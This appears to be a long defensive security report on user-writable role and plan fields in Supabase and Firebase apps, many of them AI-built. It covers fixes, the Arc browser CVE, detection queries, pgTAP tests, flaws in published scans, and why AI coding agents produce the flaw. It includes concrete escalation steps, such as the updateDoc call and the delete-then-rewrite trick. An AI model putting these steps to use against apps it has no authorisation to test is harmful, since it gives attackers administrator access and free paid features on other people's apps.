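None of the four remedies can make up for careless server code. In a later Capgo flaw, the server didn't compare the inviter's rank with the role on the invitation, so someone allowed only to invite members could invite an outsider as an administrator. VulnCheck's *capgo.app through 12.207.1 Privilege Escalation via invite_new_user_to_org* explains that the server saved the new role with the `service_role` key, which bypassed two triggers meant to prevent such promotions. The triggers presumably exempted the server, as guard triggers usually have to. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-88863* lists version 12.207.2 as the fix.

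For the example app, the strongest arrangement is to keep roles and plans in separate tables and also use column grants on `profiles`. The separate tables protect the existing privileged columns, and the grants protect any that a developer later adds to `profiles`, such as `credits`.

The first row of the table assumes that the developer has revoked the table-level grant.

| Remedy | Direct updates | Inserts | Writes through definer functions | `service_role` writes | Columns added later |
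|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column grants | Stops them | Stops them if the insert grant also lists its columns | Doesn't stop them | Doesn't stop them | Protected until someone grants them |
| Triggers | Stops them | Needs a separate insert trigger | Stops them only if the trigger doesn't exempt the function's owner | Could stop them, but usually has to exempt the server | Protected from updates only if the trigger lists permitted columns |
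| WITH CHECK conditions | Stops them if they compare with the stored value and no looser policy applies | Needs a condition on the insert policy | Doesn't stop them when the owner bypasses row-level security | Doesn't stop them | Not protected until someone adds a condition |
| Separate storage | Stops them if users have no write access to the new table | Stops them on the same terms | Doesn't stop them, so the function must check the caller | Doesn't stop them, so the server must check the request | Protected in the new table, but not in `profiles` |

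## The same flaw in Firebase security rules

Apps built on Firebase can have the same flaw, even though Firestore, its main database, has no tables, grants or policies. Firestore keeps its documents in groups called collections, so Ana's profile would be document `a1` in the `users` collection:

```
users/a1
  display_name: "Ana"
  bio: "Potter in Porto"
  role: "user"
  plan: "free"
```

Firestore is schemaless, meaning that the database doesn't fix which fields a document has. Ben's document could contain a field that Ana's lacks.

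Firebase's *Basic Security Rules* calls the developer's security rules "the only safeguard" against malicious users. A `match` line gives the path of the documents, and `allow` lines give the conditions for using them:

```
rules_version = '2';
service cloud.firestore {
  match /databases/{database}/documents {
    match /users/{userId} {
      allow read: if request.auth != null;
      allow write: if request.auth != null && request.auth.uid == userId;
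    }
  }
}
```

`{userId}` stands for the name of the document in the request, and `request.auth.uid` is the id in the sender's login token. The `allow write` line, which covers creating, updating and deleting, has the same role as the own-row policies in Supabase.

### How Ana becomes an administrator

Ana loads Firebase's browser library with the app's public settings, signs in as herself and runs this:

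```js
await updateDoc(doc(db, "users", "a1"), { role: "admin" });
```

Firestore matches the path, sets `userId` to `a1`, compares it with the `a1` in her token and saves the change. If she tries the same thing on `users/b2`, the ids differ and she gets a permission error.

Ana can also add fields that her document never had. Some apps put `admin: true` on administrators' documents and leave the field off everyone else's. In Postgres, writing to a column that doesn't exist fails, but Firestore creates the field. Ana can find the field's name in the app's browser code or by reading an administrator's profile.

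Google Cloud's *Write conditions for security rules* includes an example that lets users update their own document in `users`. A later example on the same page lets a user delete any city if the `admin` field of their `users` document is true. The examples illustrate separate features, but in an app that combined them, any user could set their own `admin` field to true and then delete every city. The first example also lets any signed-in user create a `users` document, with no check on its name or contents, so a new user could include `admin: true` when first saving their profile.

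### Comparing the document before and after

A Firestore rule can read two versions of the document. `resource.data` is the stored one, and `request.resource.data` is the complete document as it would look after the write. They correspond to `old` and `new` in a Postgres trigger.

Comparing `request.resource.data.keys()` with a list of permitted field names doesn't work for updates because, as Firebase explains, the resulting document includes the fields that the user didn't change. When Ana edits only her bio, the keys still include `role` and `plan`, so Firestore would reject the edit.

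The rule has to work out the difference between the two versions first:

```
allow update: if request.auth != null
  && request.auth.uid == userId
  && request.resource.data.diff(resource.data).affectedKeys()
       .hasOnly(['display_name', 'bio']);
```

`diff()` compares the document as it would be after the write with the stored one. `affectedKeys()` returns the names of all fields the write would add, remove or change. `hasOnly()` returns true if all those names are in the list passed to it.

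| Ana's write | Affected keys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a new bio | `bio` | saved |
| `role: "admin"` | `role` | refused |
| a new bio and `role: "admin"` | `bio`, `role` | refused, including the bio |
| the whole document, with only the bio changed | `bio` | saved |
| a new field, `admin: true` | `admin` | refused |
| a replacement document with only a name and a new bio | `bio`, `role`, `plan` | refused |

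The last row can affect a legitimate profile page. Firebase's `setDoc` call replaces the whole document unless the code specifies a merge, so a page that sends only the name and bio would delete `role` and `plan`. The developer can fix this by switching to `updateDoc`.

The rule could list forbidden fields instead of permitted ones, with `!` in front and `hasAny(['role', 'plan'])` at the end. Firebase considers the permitted list more secure because it blocks new fields by default, as a column grant does in Postgres.

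Some developers compare only the `role` field, with `request.resource.data.role == resource.data.role`. This works unless the document has no `role`. Reading a missing field causes an error, so Firestore denies the request and that user can't save anything. The `diff()` version doesn't have this problem.

This check doesn't distinguish between nested fields, because `affectedKeys()` returns only top-level names. Suppose the app keeps `theme` and `role` inside a field called `settings`, and `settings` is on the permitted list so that people can change the theme. Ana can then also change `settings.role`, because the only affected key is `settings`.

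### A separate rule for new documents

A new document has no stored version to compare with, so the update condition causes an error and nobody could create a profile with it. Creation needs its own rule:

```
allow create: if request.auth != null
  && request.auth.uid == userId
  && request.resource.data.keys().hasOnly(['display_name', 'bio']);
```

Here `keys()` is the right check, because every field in a new document comes from the sender. Ben can't include `role` at all.

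Firestore has no column defaults, so Ben's document will have no `role` or `plan`, and the app must treat him as an ordinary user on the free plan. If the app's code expects both fields to exist, the rule can permit them and fix their values:

```
  && request.resource.data.keys()
       .hasOnly(['display_name', 'bio', 'role', 'plan'])
  && request.resource.data.role == 'user'
  && request.resource.data.plan == 'free'
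```

These two rules replace the `allow write` line. Because no rule allows deletion, users can't delete their profiles, so a banned user can't delete the document that contains `is_blocked` and create a new one without the block.

### A second rule that reopens access

Firestore allows a request if any matching rule allows it, according to Google Cloud's *Structure security rules*. Adding `allow update: if false` therefore doesn't block an update that another matching rule permits. Postgres treats permissive policies the same way, but it also has restrictive policies, which Firestore lacks.

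Wildcards make the overlap easy to miss. Suppose Ana keeps private notes in a subcollection, a collection that belongs to her document, at paths such as `users/a1/notes/n1`. The rules for `users/{userId}` don't cover subcollections, so the developer adds this:

```
match /users/{userId}/{document=**} {
  allow read, write: if request.auth.uid == userId;
}
```

`{document=**}` matches paths of any depth. In version 2 of the rules language it can also match nothing, so this rule covers `users/a1` itself, and Ana can write to her `role` again. In version 1 it has to match at least one more part of the path, so her profile stays protected.

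Rules files use version 1 by default, and the line `rules_version = '2'` switches them to version 2. A developer might add that line to an old file because searching every subcollection with the same name requires version 2. The flaw would then return even if nobody edited a rule about profiles. Naming the subcollection, as in `match /users/{userId}/notes/{noteId}`, avoids this in both versions.

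A rule left over from development can do more damage, since `match /{document=**}` at the top covers the entire database. In its advice on reviewing rules, Firebase (2021) tells reviewers to stop as soon as they find such a rule with the condition `if true`, and ask for a fix. It gives one of the few good uses as access for administrators:

```
match /{document=**} {
  allow read, write: if isAdmin();
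}
```

This rule lets a real administrator change Ben's plan from the browser, a change that column grants in Supabase would block. But if `isAdmin()` reads a field that Ana can write, she can make herself an administrator and gain access to the whole database.

Firestore does avoid the Postgres problem where a loose `WITH CHECK` in the administrators' policy lets Ana's update through. Firestore evaluates each `allow` condition as a whole, so an ordinary user has to satisfy the whole condition.

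### Custom claims and separate documents

In Postgres, a column grant or a trigger can still stop Ana if somebody writes a careless policy. Firestore has no second layer like this. A Cloud Function, Firebase's server-side code, can respond to a Firestore write only after Firestore has saved it. Moving the role out of Ana's document makes a mistake in that document's rule less harmful.

One place for the role is the login token. Server code can attach custom claims to an account:

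```js
await getAuth().setCustomUserClaims("a1", { admin: true });
```

Rules can then test `request.auth.token.admin == true`. Google Cloud's *Configure custom claims on users* tells developers to set claims from their server, and users cannot set them from the browser. The token also contains details that users choose, including their display name. If a rule identifies the owner by email address, it should also check `email_verified`.

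The claims are limited to 1,000 bytes, which is plenty for a role and a plan. In the paid-plan example from Firebase's *Control Access with Custom Claims and Security Rules*, the server sets the claim after the payment succeeds, and the browser then requests a new token. The old claims apply until the browser has the new token, as with Supabase.

The same guide describes a way to shorten the wait, in which the server writes the current time to a place that the user's browser watches, and the browser fetches a new token when the value changes. This suits upgrades because Ana wants her new plan to take effect. But a demoted administrator can block the refresh in their own browser and keep using the old token until it expires.

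The alternative is a separate document, such as `accounts/a1`, with the role and plan in it:

```
match /accounts/{userId} {
  allow read: if request.auth != null && request.auth.uid == userId;
}
```

No rule permits writes, so only server code, which bypasses the rules, can change the document. Keeping `plan` out of `users/a1` also keeps it private. Firestore always returns whole documents, so if `plan` were in `users/a1`, every member who can see Ana's profile could also see what she pays for.

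Firebase's own example puts sensitive fields in a subcollection called `private` under each employee's document. In the example app, that subcollection would be `users/a1/private/...`, and the notes rule with `{document=**}` would let Ana write to it in both version 1 and version 2, so a separate top-level collection is safer.

Other rules can look up the role with `get()`:

```
get(/databases/$(database)/documents/accounts/$(request.auth.uid))
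  .data.role == 'admin'
```

Google charges for each lookup as a read, even if the rule rejects the request, and allows at most ten lookups per single-document request. But a role change takes effect on the next request. The lookup doesn't go through the security rules, so it needs no equivalent of a security definer function and can't cause the infinite recursion error that Postgres users run into.

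### Realtime Database

Firebase's older database, Realtime Database, stores all its data in one JSON tree and has a different rules language. Write permission passes down the tree, so if Ana can write to `users/a1`, she can write to everything below it. Firebase's *Learn the core syntax of the Realtime Database Security Rules language* explains that a rule further down can't take that permission away, so setting `".write": false` on `role` doesn't stop her from changing it.

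A `.validate` rule can stop her, because the database runs it after a `.write` rule has granted access and requires it to pass at every level:

```json
"$uid": {
  ".write": "auth.uid === $uid",
  "display_name": { ".validate": "newData.isString()" },
  "bio": { ".validate": "newData.isString()" },
  "role": { ".validate": "newData.val() === data.val()" },
  "plan": { ".validate": "newData.val() === data.val()" },
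  "$other": { ".validate": false }
}
```

`data` is the stored value and `newData` is the value after the write. `$other` matches any field not named above it, so new fields are forbidden by default. Nick and van Puffelen discussed both techniques in a Stack Overflow exchange about a messages app.

The catch is that Firebase doesn't run `.validate` rules on deletions. Ana can delete her `role`, which gains her nothing, but a banned user can delete `is_blocked`. The comparison also causes trouble at signup, because with no stored value even `role: "user"` fails. A developer might fix that by also accepting any value when none exists yet:

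```json
"role": { ".validate": "!data.exists() || newData.val() === data.val()" }
```

Ana can now become an administrator in two requests. The first deletes her role, and the second writes `admin` to the empty place.

It is simpler to grant write permission only on the fields she may edit:

```json
"$uid": {
  ".read": "auth.uid === $uid",
  "display_name": { ".write": "auth.uid === $uid" },
  "bio": { ".write": "auth.uid === $uid" }
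}
```

This works much like a column grant. Ana can't change or delete `role`, because no rule gives her write permission on that field or any path above it. The profile page has to update the two fields by name, since she can no longer replace the whole record. The server can create the other fields at signup.

### The Arc browser flaw

Programmers made this kind of mistake in Firebase before AI tools wrote the rules. In August 2024, a security researcher found one in the Arc web browser. Arc let users customise websites with Boosts, small pieces of styling or JavaScript that it stored in Firestore. Each Boost had a `creatorID` field, and the browser loaded the Boosts whose `creatorID` matched the user's ID. According to Arc, misconfigured rules let users change that field after creating a Boost.

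An attacker could write a Boost containing malicious JavaScript and then change its `creatorID` to another user's id. The victim's browser would load the Boost as the victim's own and run the code on whichever website the attacker had chosen. The victim didn't have to click anything, but the attacker needed their user id. Arc had blocked people from sharing Boosts that contained JavaScript because of the danger, but attackers could bypass that restriction by changing `creatorID`.

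The researcher's account, kibty.town's *gaining access to anyones browser without them even visiting a website*, reports that a Boost could also run on the browser's own settings page. Arc fixed the flaw on August 26, the day after the researcher made contact, and said no members had been affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-45489* (2024) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

Ana changes a field to raise her own rights, while Arc's attacker changed one to hand a document to someone else. The usual own-row policy in Postgres prevents such a handover. In Firestore, if a field records who owns a document, the rule needs to check that field in both versions, as Firebase's basic guide does:

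```
allow update: if request.auth.uid == resource.data.author_uid
  && request.auth.uid == request.resource.data.author_uid;
```

A rule with only the first line would have the effect Arc described. According to INCIBE's record, attackers could also create a Boost under another user's id, so the rule for new documents needs the check too. Profiles at `users/{userId}` don't have this problem because the owner's id is part of the path, which an update can't change.

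### Rules written by AI tools

It is hard to say how often AI tools write the flawed rule for Firebase. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) found broken access control in 64% of 200 AI-built apps, but its headline figures don't separate Firebase apps from others. Google's own tools provide more evidence because their instructions to AI agents are public.

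Google encourages people to let agents write these rules. Firebase's *AI Prompt* for setting up a backend has the agent create a Firestore database, write the code that uses it, and then write and deploy the security rules.

Firebase's command-line tool also includes a longer prompt just for generating rules. Firebase has the agent study the app's code, draft rules that deny everything by default, and then try to break them with 14 listed attacks. These include changing the `uid` field to steal a document, sending a malformed email address and exceeding length limits. None of the attacks mentions a role or a plan. Two of them, "modifying immutable fields" and "verifying field-level security", would cover `role` if the agent recognised it as privileged, but the examples of immutable fields are `createdAt` and `authorId`. The prompt's ready-made functions protect only `uid`.

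The agent next runs a validation tool that covers Firestore, Realtime Database and file storage (Firebase, 2025). The prompt uses this tool to check syntax, so the rule that lets Ana become an administrator passes because its syntax is valid. Finally, the agent writes and runs tests. The prompt tells it to make them comprehensive and "aim for 10% rule coverage", presumably a typo for 100%.

Firebase warns developers not to trust the generated rules until a person has approved them. This is sensible advice for programmers, but many customers of AI app builders can't read the rules they would be approving.

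Google's newer instructions come closer to addressing the flaw. They are skills, which are packages of guidance that a coding agent loads when it needs them. By May, according to Gen Agent Trust Hub's *firebase-firestore* (2026), the Firestore skill required agents to try attacks on their own rules, including privilege escalation.

Another skill, from Firebase (2026), audits existing rules. A skills directory first listed it on April 27 and had counted about 46,100 installs by mid-June. The first check in the copy on Remote OpenClaw is whether a user can create a valid document and then update it, for example to change their role, which is almost exactly Ana's attack. The copy also includes a warning that a list of permitted fields doesn't restrict who may edit them, so the rule still needs an ownership check.

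The auditor's scoring scale, which runs from 1 (worst) to 5, is less reliable for plans. Privilege escalation scores 1 and self-assigned roles score 2, while updates that affect only the user's own data score 4 (minor). When Ana changes `plan` to `pro`, she edits only her own document, so an agent that applied the scale literally could report free access to every paid feature as a minor problem.

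An agent may also never run the audit. Firebase says that assistants load a skill when its description matches the user's request, and this skill's description is about auditing Firestore rules. Someone who asks for a profile page and a paid plan hasn't asked for an audit, though they can start the skill by name if they know it exists.

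## How the flaw is detected and how often it has been found

An app's owner can check for a writable `role` column in a few minutes by listing the columns users can write to and then trying to change one. Outsiders can't check properly without an account, so published counts are few and hard to compare.

### Listing the columns users can write

This query runs in the SQL editor of the Supabase dashboard:

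```sql
select c.relname as table_name, a.attname as column_name
from pg_class c
join pg_attribute a on a.attrelid = c.oid
where c.relnamespace = 'public'::regnamespace
  and c.relkind in ('r', 'p', 'v')
  and a.attnum > 0 and not a.attisdropped
  and has_column_privilege('authenticated', c.oid, a.attnum, 'UPDATE')
  and (
    not c.relrowsecurity
    or exists (
      select 1 from pg_policies p
      where p.schemaname = 'public' and p.tablename = c.relname
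        and p.permissive = 'PERMISSIVE'
        and p.cmd in ('UPDATE', 'ALL')
        and p.roles::text[] && array['authenticated', 'public']
    )
  )
order by c.relname, a.attnum;
```

The built-in Postgres function `has_column_privilege` returns true if a role holds the privilege on the column or on the whole table. The last condition keeps only tables where row-level security is off or where some update policy applies to signed-in users.

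For `profiles` with its original rules, the query returns `id`, `display_name`, `bio`, `role` and `plan`. With the column grants in place, it returns only `display_name` and `bio`. If the developer ran `revoke update (role)` but left the table-level grant in place, the query still returns all five columns, so it also detects that mistake.

The query doesn't check triggers or the conditions inside policies, so its results still need testing. For example, it lists `role` even if a trigger protects that column. It also lists some views that Postgres can't update. Changing `'UPDATE'` to `'INSERT'` in both places lists the columns users can set when they create a row.

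The similar function `has_table_privilege` is less suitable here because it checks only table-level grants. It would return false for a user whose only permission came from a stray `grant update (role)`. Supabase uses it in a sample test to confirm that browsers have no write permission on a table of announcements.

### Trying the change with a test account

Whether Ana can really change her role depends on the grants, policies and triggers together, and the simplest way to find out is to try it. The SQL editor is the wrong place for this, because it runs as `postgres` and bypasses row-level security. This script signs in as an ordinary test user:

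```js
import { createClient } from "@supabase/supabase-js";

const supabase = createClient(PROJECT_URL, PUBLISHABLE_KEY);
const { data: { user } } = await supabase.auth.signInWithPassword({
  email: "test@example.com",
  password: TEST_PASSWORD,
});

async function attempt(changes) {
  const { error } = await supabase
    .from("profiles").update(changes).eq("id", user.id);
  const { data } = await supabase
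    .from("profiles").select("bio, role").eq("id", user.id).single();
  console.log(error?.code, data);
}

await attempt({ bio: "test " + Date.now() });
await attempt({ role: "admin" });
```

Each attempt sends an update and then reads the stored values in a separate request. The new bio should be saved. The second attempt can end in several ways:

| Error code | Stored role | What it means |
|---|---|---|
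| none | `admin` | the app has the flaw |
| none | `user` | a trigger restored the old value, or the update matched no row |
| 42501 | `user` | a grant or a policy refused the change |
| P0001 | `user` | a trigger raised an error |
| 42P17 | `user` | recursive policies are blocking every update, so the test proves nothing |

The second row of the table is the easiest to misread, because the Data API returns the same success code when an update matches no rows as when it changes one. A tester who checks only the reply might conclude that the role changed, and one who checks only the stored role might conclude that the app is safe when the update never reached a row. An update matches no rows if the test account has no profile, the script uses the wrong id, or the session has expired and the request went out without a login. A successful bio edit rules these out because it shows that the login,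 the id and the policy all work.

The test should use a role that the app recognises. If a constraint limits the column to `user` and `admin`, an invented value such as `test` would fail even though `admin` might succeed. Writing `user` again is also a poor test, because a trigger that compares the old and new values would not block an unchanged role.

If the attack works, the test account becomes an administrator of the real app, so the owner should either run the script on a copy of the project or reset the account from the dashboard immediately afterward. The test is worth repeating for every privileged column the query lists, and for inserts and upserts.

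In a Firebase app, the equivalent check is to call `updateDoc` and then `getDocFromServer`. The second call reads from the server because Firebase's library keeps a local copy of the data, which can briefly show a change that the server is about to reject.

### A test that runs with every change

A manual test covers the app as it was that day. pgTAP, a Postgres extension for writing tests in SQL, can repeat the check whenever someone changes the database. The following file goes in `supabase/tests/`, and the command `supabase test db` runs it:

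```sql
begin;
select plan(3);

insert into auth.users (id, email)
values ('11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111', 'ana@example.com');
insert into profiles (id, display_name)
values ('11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111', 'Ana')
on conflict (id) do nothing;

set local request.jwt.claim.sub = '11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111';
set local role authenticated;

select results_eq(
  $$update profiles set bio = 'Potter in Lisbon'
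    where id = '11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111' returning bio$$,
  array['Potter in Lisbon'],
  'the owner can change their bio');

select throws_ok(
  $$update profiles set role = 'admin'
    where id = '11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111'$$,
  '42501', null,
  'the owner cannot change their role');

select results_eq(
  $$select role from profiles
    where id = '11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111'$$,
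  array['user'],
  'the stored role is still user');

select * from finish();
rollback;
```

The two `set local` lines make the rest of the file run as Ana. On a table with the flaw, the second and third assertions fail. The `rollback` at the end removes the test data.

If the fix is a trigger that raises an error, the expected error code is `'P0001'` instead of `'42501'`. If the trigger silently restores the old value, it raises no error, so the developer should replace the second assertion with a plain update and rely on the third.

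pgTAP also has an assertion called `lives_ok`, which passes if a statement runs without an error. Supabase warns against using it to prove that a write worked, because it passes when the write matched zero rows. The bio test avoids this with `returning`, which gives back the saved value.

A test that names `role` won't notice a `credits` column added next month. An app that relies on column grants can test the whole list of writable columns instead:

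```sql
select set_eq(
  $$select attname::text from pg_attribute
    where attrelid = 'public.profiles'::regclass
      and attnum > 0 and not attisdropped
      and has_column_privilege('authenticated', attrelid, attnum, 'UPDATE')$$,
  array['display_name', 'bio'],
  'users can update only these columns');
```

The number in `plan` then goes up to 4. This assertion also fails if an AI agent follows the hint in a "permission denied" error and grants update on the whole table again.

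### Supabase's fourteen sample assertions

Supabase's row-level security guide has its own pgTAP file for a `profiles` table, and tells readers to add a version of it for each table to which they adapt the policies. It has 14 assertions. If the table also had a `role` column that its owner could write, all of them would still pass:

| Sender | Assertions | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| signed-out visitor | 4 | can't read, create, update or delete profiles |
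| owner | 4 | can create, read, update and delete their own profile |
| another signed-in user | 4 | can't create a profile for the owner, and can't read, update or delete the owner's |
| owner again | 2 | the row is unchanged after the other user's attempts |

Every refusal in the file involves a visitor without an account or a user trying to access someone else's row. The only update by the owner sets `avatar_url`, which the owner is allowed to change, so no assertion checks what happens when the owner tries to write a forbidden column in their own row.

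The test file is adequate for the guide's own table, but it becomes a problem when someone adapts it, particularly an AI agent that treats a passing suite as proof. The guide calls for tests of allowed and denied cases for each of the four operations, for both signed-out and signed-in users. A developer could follow those instructions fully without testing any forbidden column.

### What the automatic checkers cover

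Supabase projects come with automatic checks of the database's structure, each described in Supabase's *Advisors*. The checks run in the dashboard, and AI agents can also request the results. The closest ones detect related mistakes, such as a table whose policies have no effect because row-level security is off, or one with row-level security on but no policies. The `profiles` table passes both. Another check, for policies that trust `user_metadata`, doesn't apply to it.

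Check 0006 warns when a table has several permissive policies for the same operation. It would flag a table where a developer added a strict policy but left the loose one in place. However, it would also flag a harmless pair, and it does not flag a table with only the loose policy. Its worked example can also mislead. In the example, two policies let employees see too many colleagues' records because Postgres combines them with OR. The suggested repair merges them into one policy that still uses OR, so the access stays too broad.

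The advice for check 0002 can lead developers to introduce the flaw. To stop an app exposing its login table, it suggests creating a `profiles` table with a policy that lets users update their own rows, and recommends that table as "a logical place to store any additional user metadata". The example table is safe because it holds only names, but if a developer follows the suggestion and adds a `plan` column, users can change their own plan.

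Third-party checkers can examine policies in more depth, but they still work at the level of rows. The open-source checker described in ecosyste.ms' *pgrls* has 64 rules and can print a grid of which roles can run which commands on which tables, but the grid doesn't include columns. One of its automatic fixes adds a WITH CHECK condition that repeats the USING condition. Postgres would have applied that condition anyway, so Ana could still change her role. Another fix is more useful here because it replaces `with check (true)` with the policy's USING condition, which would close the gap that a careless administrator policy opens for everyone else.

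Lovable added a security scan in April 2025. Matt Palmer, one of the people who had reported insecure Lovable databases to the company, examined the scan and wrote in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that it only checked whether a table had any policy, not whether the policy was right. A policy that lets users update their own row would pass such a check. Lovable may well have improved the scan, and an owner can find out what it catches now by running it on a test project that has the flaw.

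None of these tools can reliably identify privileged columns from the structure alone. A checker can guess from names like `is_admin`, but a column called `status` might hold "away" or "paid", and only somebody who knows the app can say whether it is privileged.

### Why a scan without a login misses it

Many published scans of AI-built apps use only the publishable key and never log in. Their requests run as `anon`, with no user id, but the own-row policy on `profiles` applies only to the `authenticated` role. Even without that restriction, the policy would match no rows, because it would compare each row's id with NULL.

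So the scanner's attempt to change a role fails. It gets either an empty success response, with no role changed, or a "permission denied" error. Neither result shows whether Ana could change her own role after signing in.

*We scanned 40 AI-built production apps*, by Birol_Dev, reports critical problems in 8 of the 40 apps, mostly secret keys in the page's code and missing row-level security. Birol_Dev notes that the scan used the public key, didn't log in and didn't test writes. Any of the 32 apps without critical findings may therefore still have let users make themselves administrators.

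To find the flaw from outside, a scanner would have to register an account and try to give it administrator rights. If this worked on someone else's live app, the tester would have taken those rights without permission, which may be illegal and which most researchers would rightly avoid.

A signed-in scanner can test the grants without changing any data by sending an update with `role: "admin"` and a filter that matches no row. A 42501 error means the grants don't allow the update, and an empty result means they do. The test doesn't show whether a trigger or WITH CHECK condition would block a real update, because those only run when there is a row to save.

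### CVE-2025-48757 is a different flaw

Articles about insecure Lovable apps often cite CVE-2025-48757, which is easy to confuse with the writable role column because both involve weak Supabase policies. According to *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), from the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, it lets "remote unauthenticated attackers" read or write tables in sites that Lovable generated. The writable role column is a different flaw because Ana has signed in and changes her own row.

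Palmer found the problem on March 20, 2025, in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Changing one request returned the whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses. Palmer worked at Replit, which makes a competing app builder. Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that opened the homepage of each project in Lovable's public showcase, recorded the page's requests and changed them to fetch all the data. They found 303 exposed endpoints in 170 of 1,645 projects (10.3%).

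That figure is sometimes useful, but it doesn't measure how common the role flaw is, because the script tested read access from homepages. Palmer notes that it didn't try areas behind a login.

A follow-up test on Linkable in May found a flaw closer to the one this report covers. The site now appeared to restrict requests from signed-in users, but the restrictions disappeared when the researchers removed the login token. They then inserted a record with `payment_status` set to `paid`, which bypassed the Stripe payment. As with Ana's `plan`, the sender chose a value that only the server should set. Unlike a request under an own-row policy, this one worked only without a login, so an owner should test both with and without one.

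Fixing the CVE can leave the role flaw in place. The technical advisory *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) recommends enabling row-level security and restricting access by comparing `auth.uid()` with the row's user id. An app that does this for updates has an own-row update policy. The advisory notes that row-level security works on whole rows and suggests separate tables or column privileges, though it raises this because people could read sensitive columns. It also recommends checking table grants. Its examples for manual testing are a visitor without a login and a user trying to reach another user's data, the same two cases that Supabase's sample tests cover.

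Lovable disputes the CVE, on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data.

### The 1,072-site scan

For *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), Symbiotic Security searched for sites that used Supabase and came from Lovable, v0, Bolt, Replit or Windsurf, then ran 80 rules on each. As part of the scan, the company tried to read, insert, change and delete data with only the public key. It didn't test as a signed-in user, so the scan didn't look for users who can change their own role.

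The 98% figure has little to do with databases. It counts the 1,046 sites with at least one finding, and the same number lacked a Permissions-Policy header, a browser setting that the company rates as low severity. The scan also flagged a public key in the page's code as high severity on 308 sites, although the article later explains that the key is public by design.

Symbiotic Security reports that anyone could change or delete records without logging in on 172 sites (about 16%), which make up all but one of the 173 sites with a critical finding. But the company found tables that anyone could fully read on only 39 sites, so on at least 133 sites, strangers could supposedly change data they couldn't fully read. That should be rare, because an update with a filter can only change rows that the sender is also allowed to read.

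The most likely explanation is again the zero-row update. If a `profiles` table has correct policies but still has Supabase's old default grants, an anonymous update matches no rows, yet the Data API returns a success code. The company says that it tested whether the operation succeeds and that the scanner modified no data. If the test relied on the success code alone, it would have reported the protected table as open to everyone. Some of the 172 sites may really be open, but the article doesn't give enough detail to tell how many.

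The reported figure could also be too low. A scanner needs the key to test a database, and Symbiotic Security reports finding keys on only 308 sites. If it had no key for the other 764, it couldn't have tested their policies.

The tables that the scan could access without a login included `profiles` on eight sites and `user_roles` on three. If strangers could write to `user_roles` as well as read it, they could appoint administrators, but that would be a fault in how the app protects the roles table, not in its own-row policy.

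### How often has it been found?

Nobody has published a representative rate for this flaw. The 200-app study by Deng and colleagues doesn't supply one either, since it counts broken access control as a whole. What exists is one small audit of source code, one case from a live app, and several larger scans that couldn't have found it:

| Source | Apps | How they were checked | Result for this flaw |
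|---|---|---|---|
| SystAgProject (2026), in *I Audited 21 Public Vibe-Coded Apps in 48 Hours* | 21 | a language model read the source code | 6, in a group that includes other flaws |
| heavymemory | 3 | signed up as a normal user | 1 |
| Palmer | 1,645 | homepage requests, no login | not tested |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 | public key, no login | not tested |
| Birol_Dev | 40 | public key, read only | not tested |

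The 21-app audit comes closest to a count of how often the flaw occurs. Its author sells the auditing tool, VibeScan, for $49 a report. The apps were the first results, within certain limits on size and popularity, of a GitHub search for phrases such as "Built with Lovable". Claude Opus 4.7 then read the code and reported faults. According to the author, 6 of the 21 codebases let users switch on their own `is_admin` flag because the profile row is writable.

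The article gives this as 32%, but 6 of 21 is 29%. The group is also broader than its description, because the program sorted findings by matching words in their titles. The examples include users setting their own order totals and an administrators' endpoint with no login check, which are different flaws, so fewer than six apps may have an admin column that users can write to.

The number may also be above six, because eight of the apps got only a preview audit of about 12 files each. If the file containing the policies wasn't among them, the model couldn't have found the flaw. The article also doesn't describe anyone confirming the findings by signing in to a running app, and a model reading one migration could easily miss a trigger in another. Many public repositories are demos that never had a real user.

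Even if the sample were random and all six findings were correct, 21 apps are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 21 is about 14% to 50%.

*Your First Supabase RLS Policy, Without Exposing Your Whole Database*, by the same author, lists an update policy that lets users change their own role as one of the usual faults in the apps audited each week, but gives no figure for how often it occurs.

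The live case is the Stripe marketplace from heavymemory's February 2026 audit, which is good evidence that the flaw occurs in apps that handle real money. The audit found the flaw in one of three products, but that result can't be used to estimate how common it is. The products came from the auditor's Reddit feed, and the auditor probably would not have written an article if an afternoon of testing had found nothing. The third product had a different problem that let anyone download a database of 681,000 salary records without logging in.

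A better figure would need a random sample of live apps that keep a privileged column in a row users can edit. Researchers would have to test each app while signed in, or read all of its grants, policies and triggers. Outside researchers would need each owner's permission for the signed-in test. Supabase could more easily run the query at the start of this section across its projects, because the query reads only the structure of a database and not customers' data. It could then count the tables that let signed-in users write to a column called `role`, `is_admin` or `plan`. The count would be an upper estimate for those three names, because it would include some apps protected by triggers and some where nothing reads the column.

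## Why AI app builders keep generating it

A customer who wants the example app might type, "Let people sign up and edit their profile, and give me a page where I can see all the invoices." The customer hasn't said who may change `role`. An app that lets every user change it still does everything the customer asked for, so neither the agent nor the customer sees anything to fix.

### A rule that nobody wrote down

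The best evidence for this explanation comes from Deng and colleagues, who studied how security flaws get into AI-built apps. They searched GitHub for the traces that Lovable and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leave in a project. They found 74,800 repositories and kept 9,041 in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits and lines of code. Of these, 984 were live web apps, and the researchers audited a random 200.

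Two AI coding agents each reviewed every app using two different sets of security instructions. They produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. The researchers merged the duplicates and had another agent test the rest with harmless requests to the live apps. Two of the researchers then checked what remained and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 182 of the 200 apps. Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the apps. A user-writable role column would belong in that category, but the paper has no separate count of role columns.

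Two authors read the code, its history and the comments around it to find out how each vulnerability arose. They attributed 658 of the 1,186 (55.5%) to what they call hidden security rules, which safe code has to follow but the user's request doesn't mention. Examples include hashing passwords and checking permissions on the server. Code that breaks such a rule, such as a user-writable role column, often works normally, so the customer has no reason to complain.

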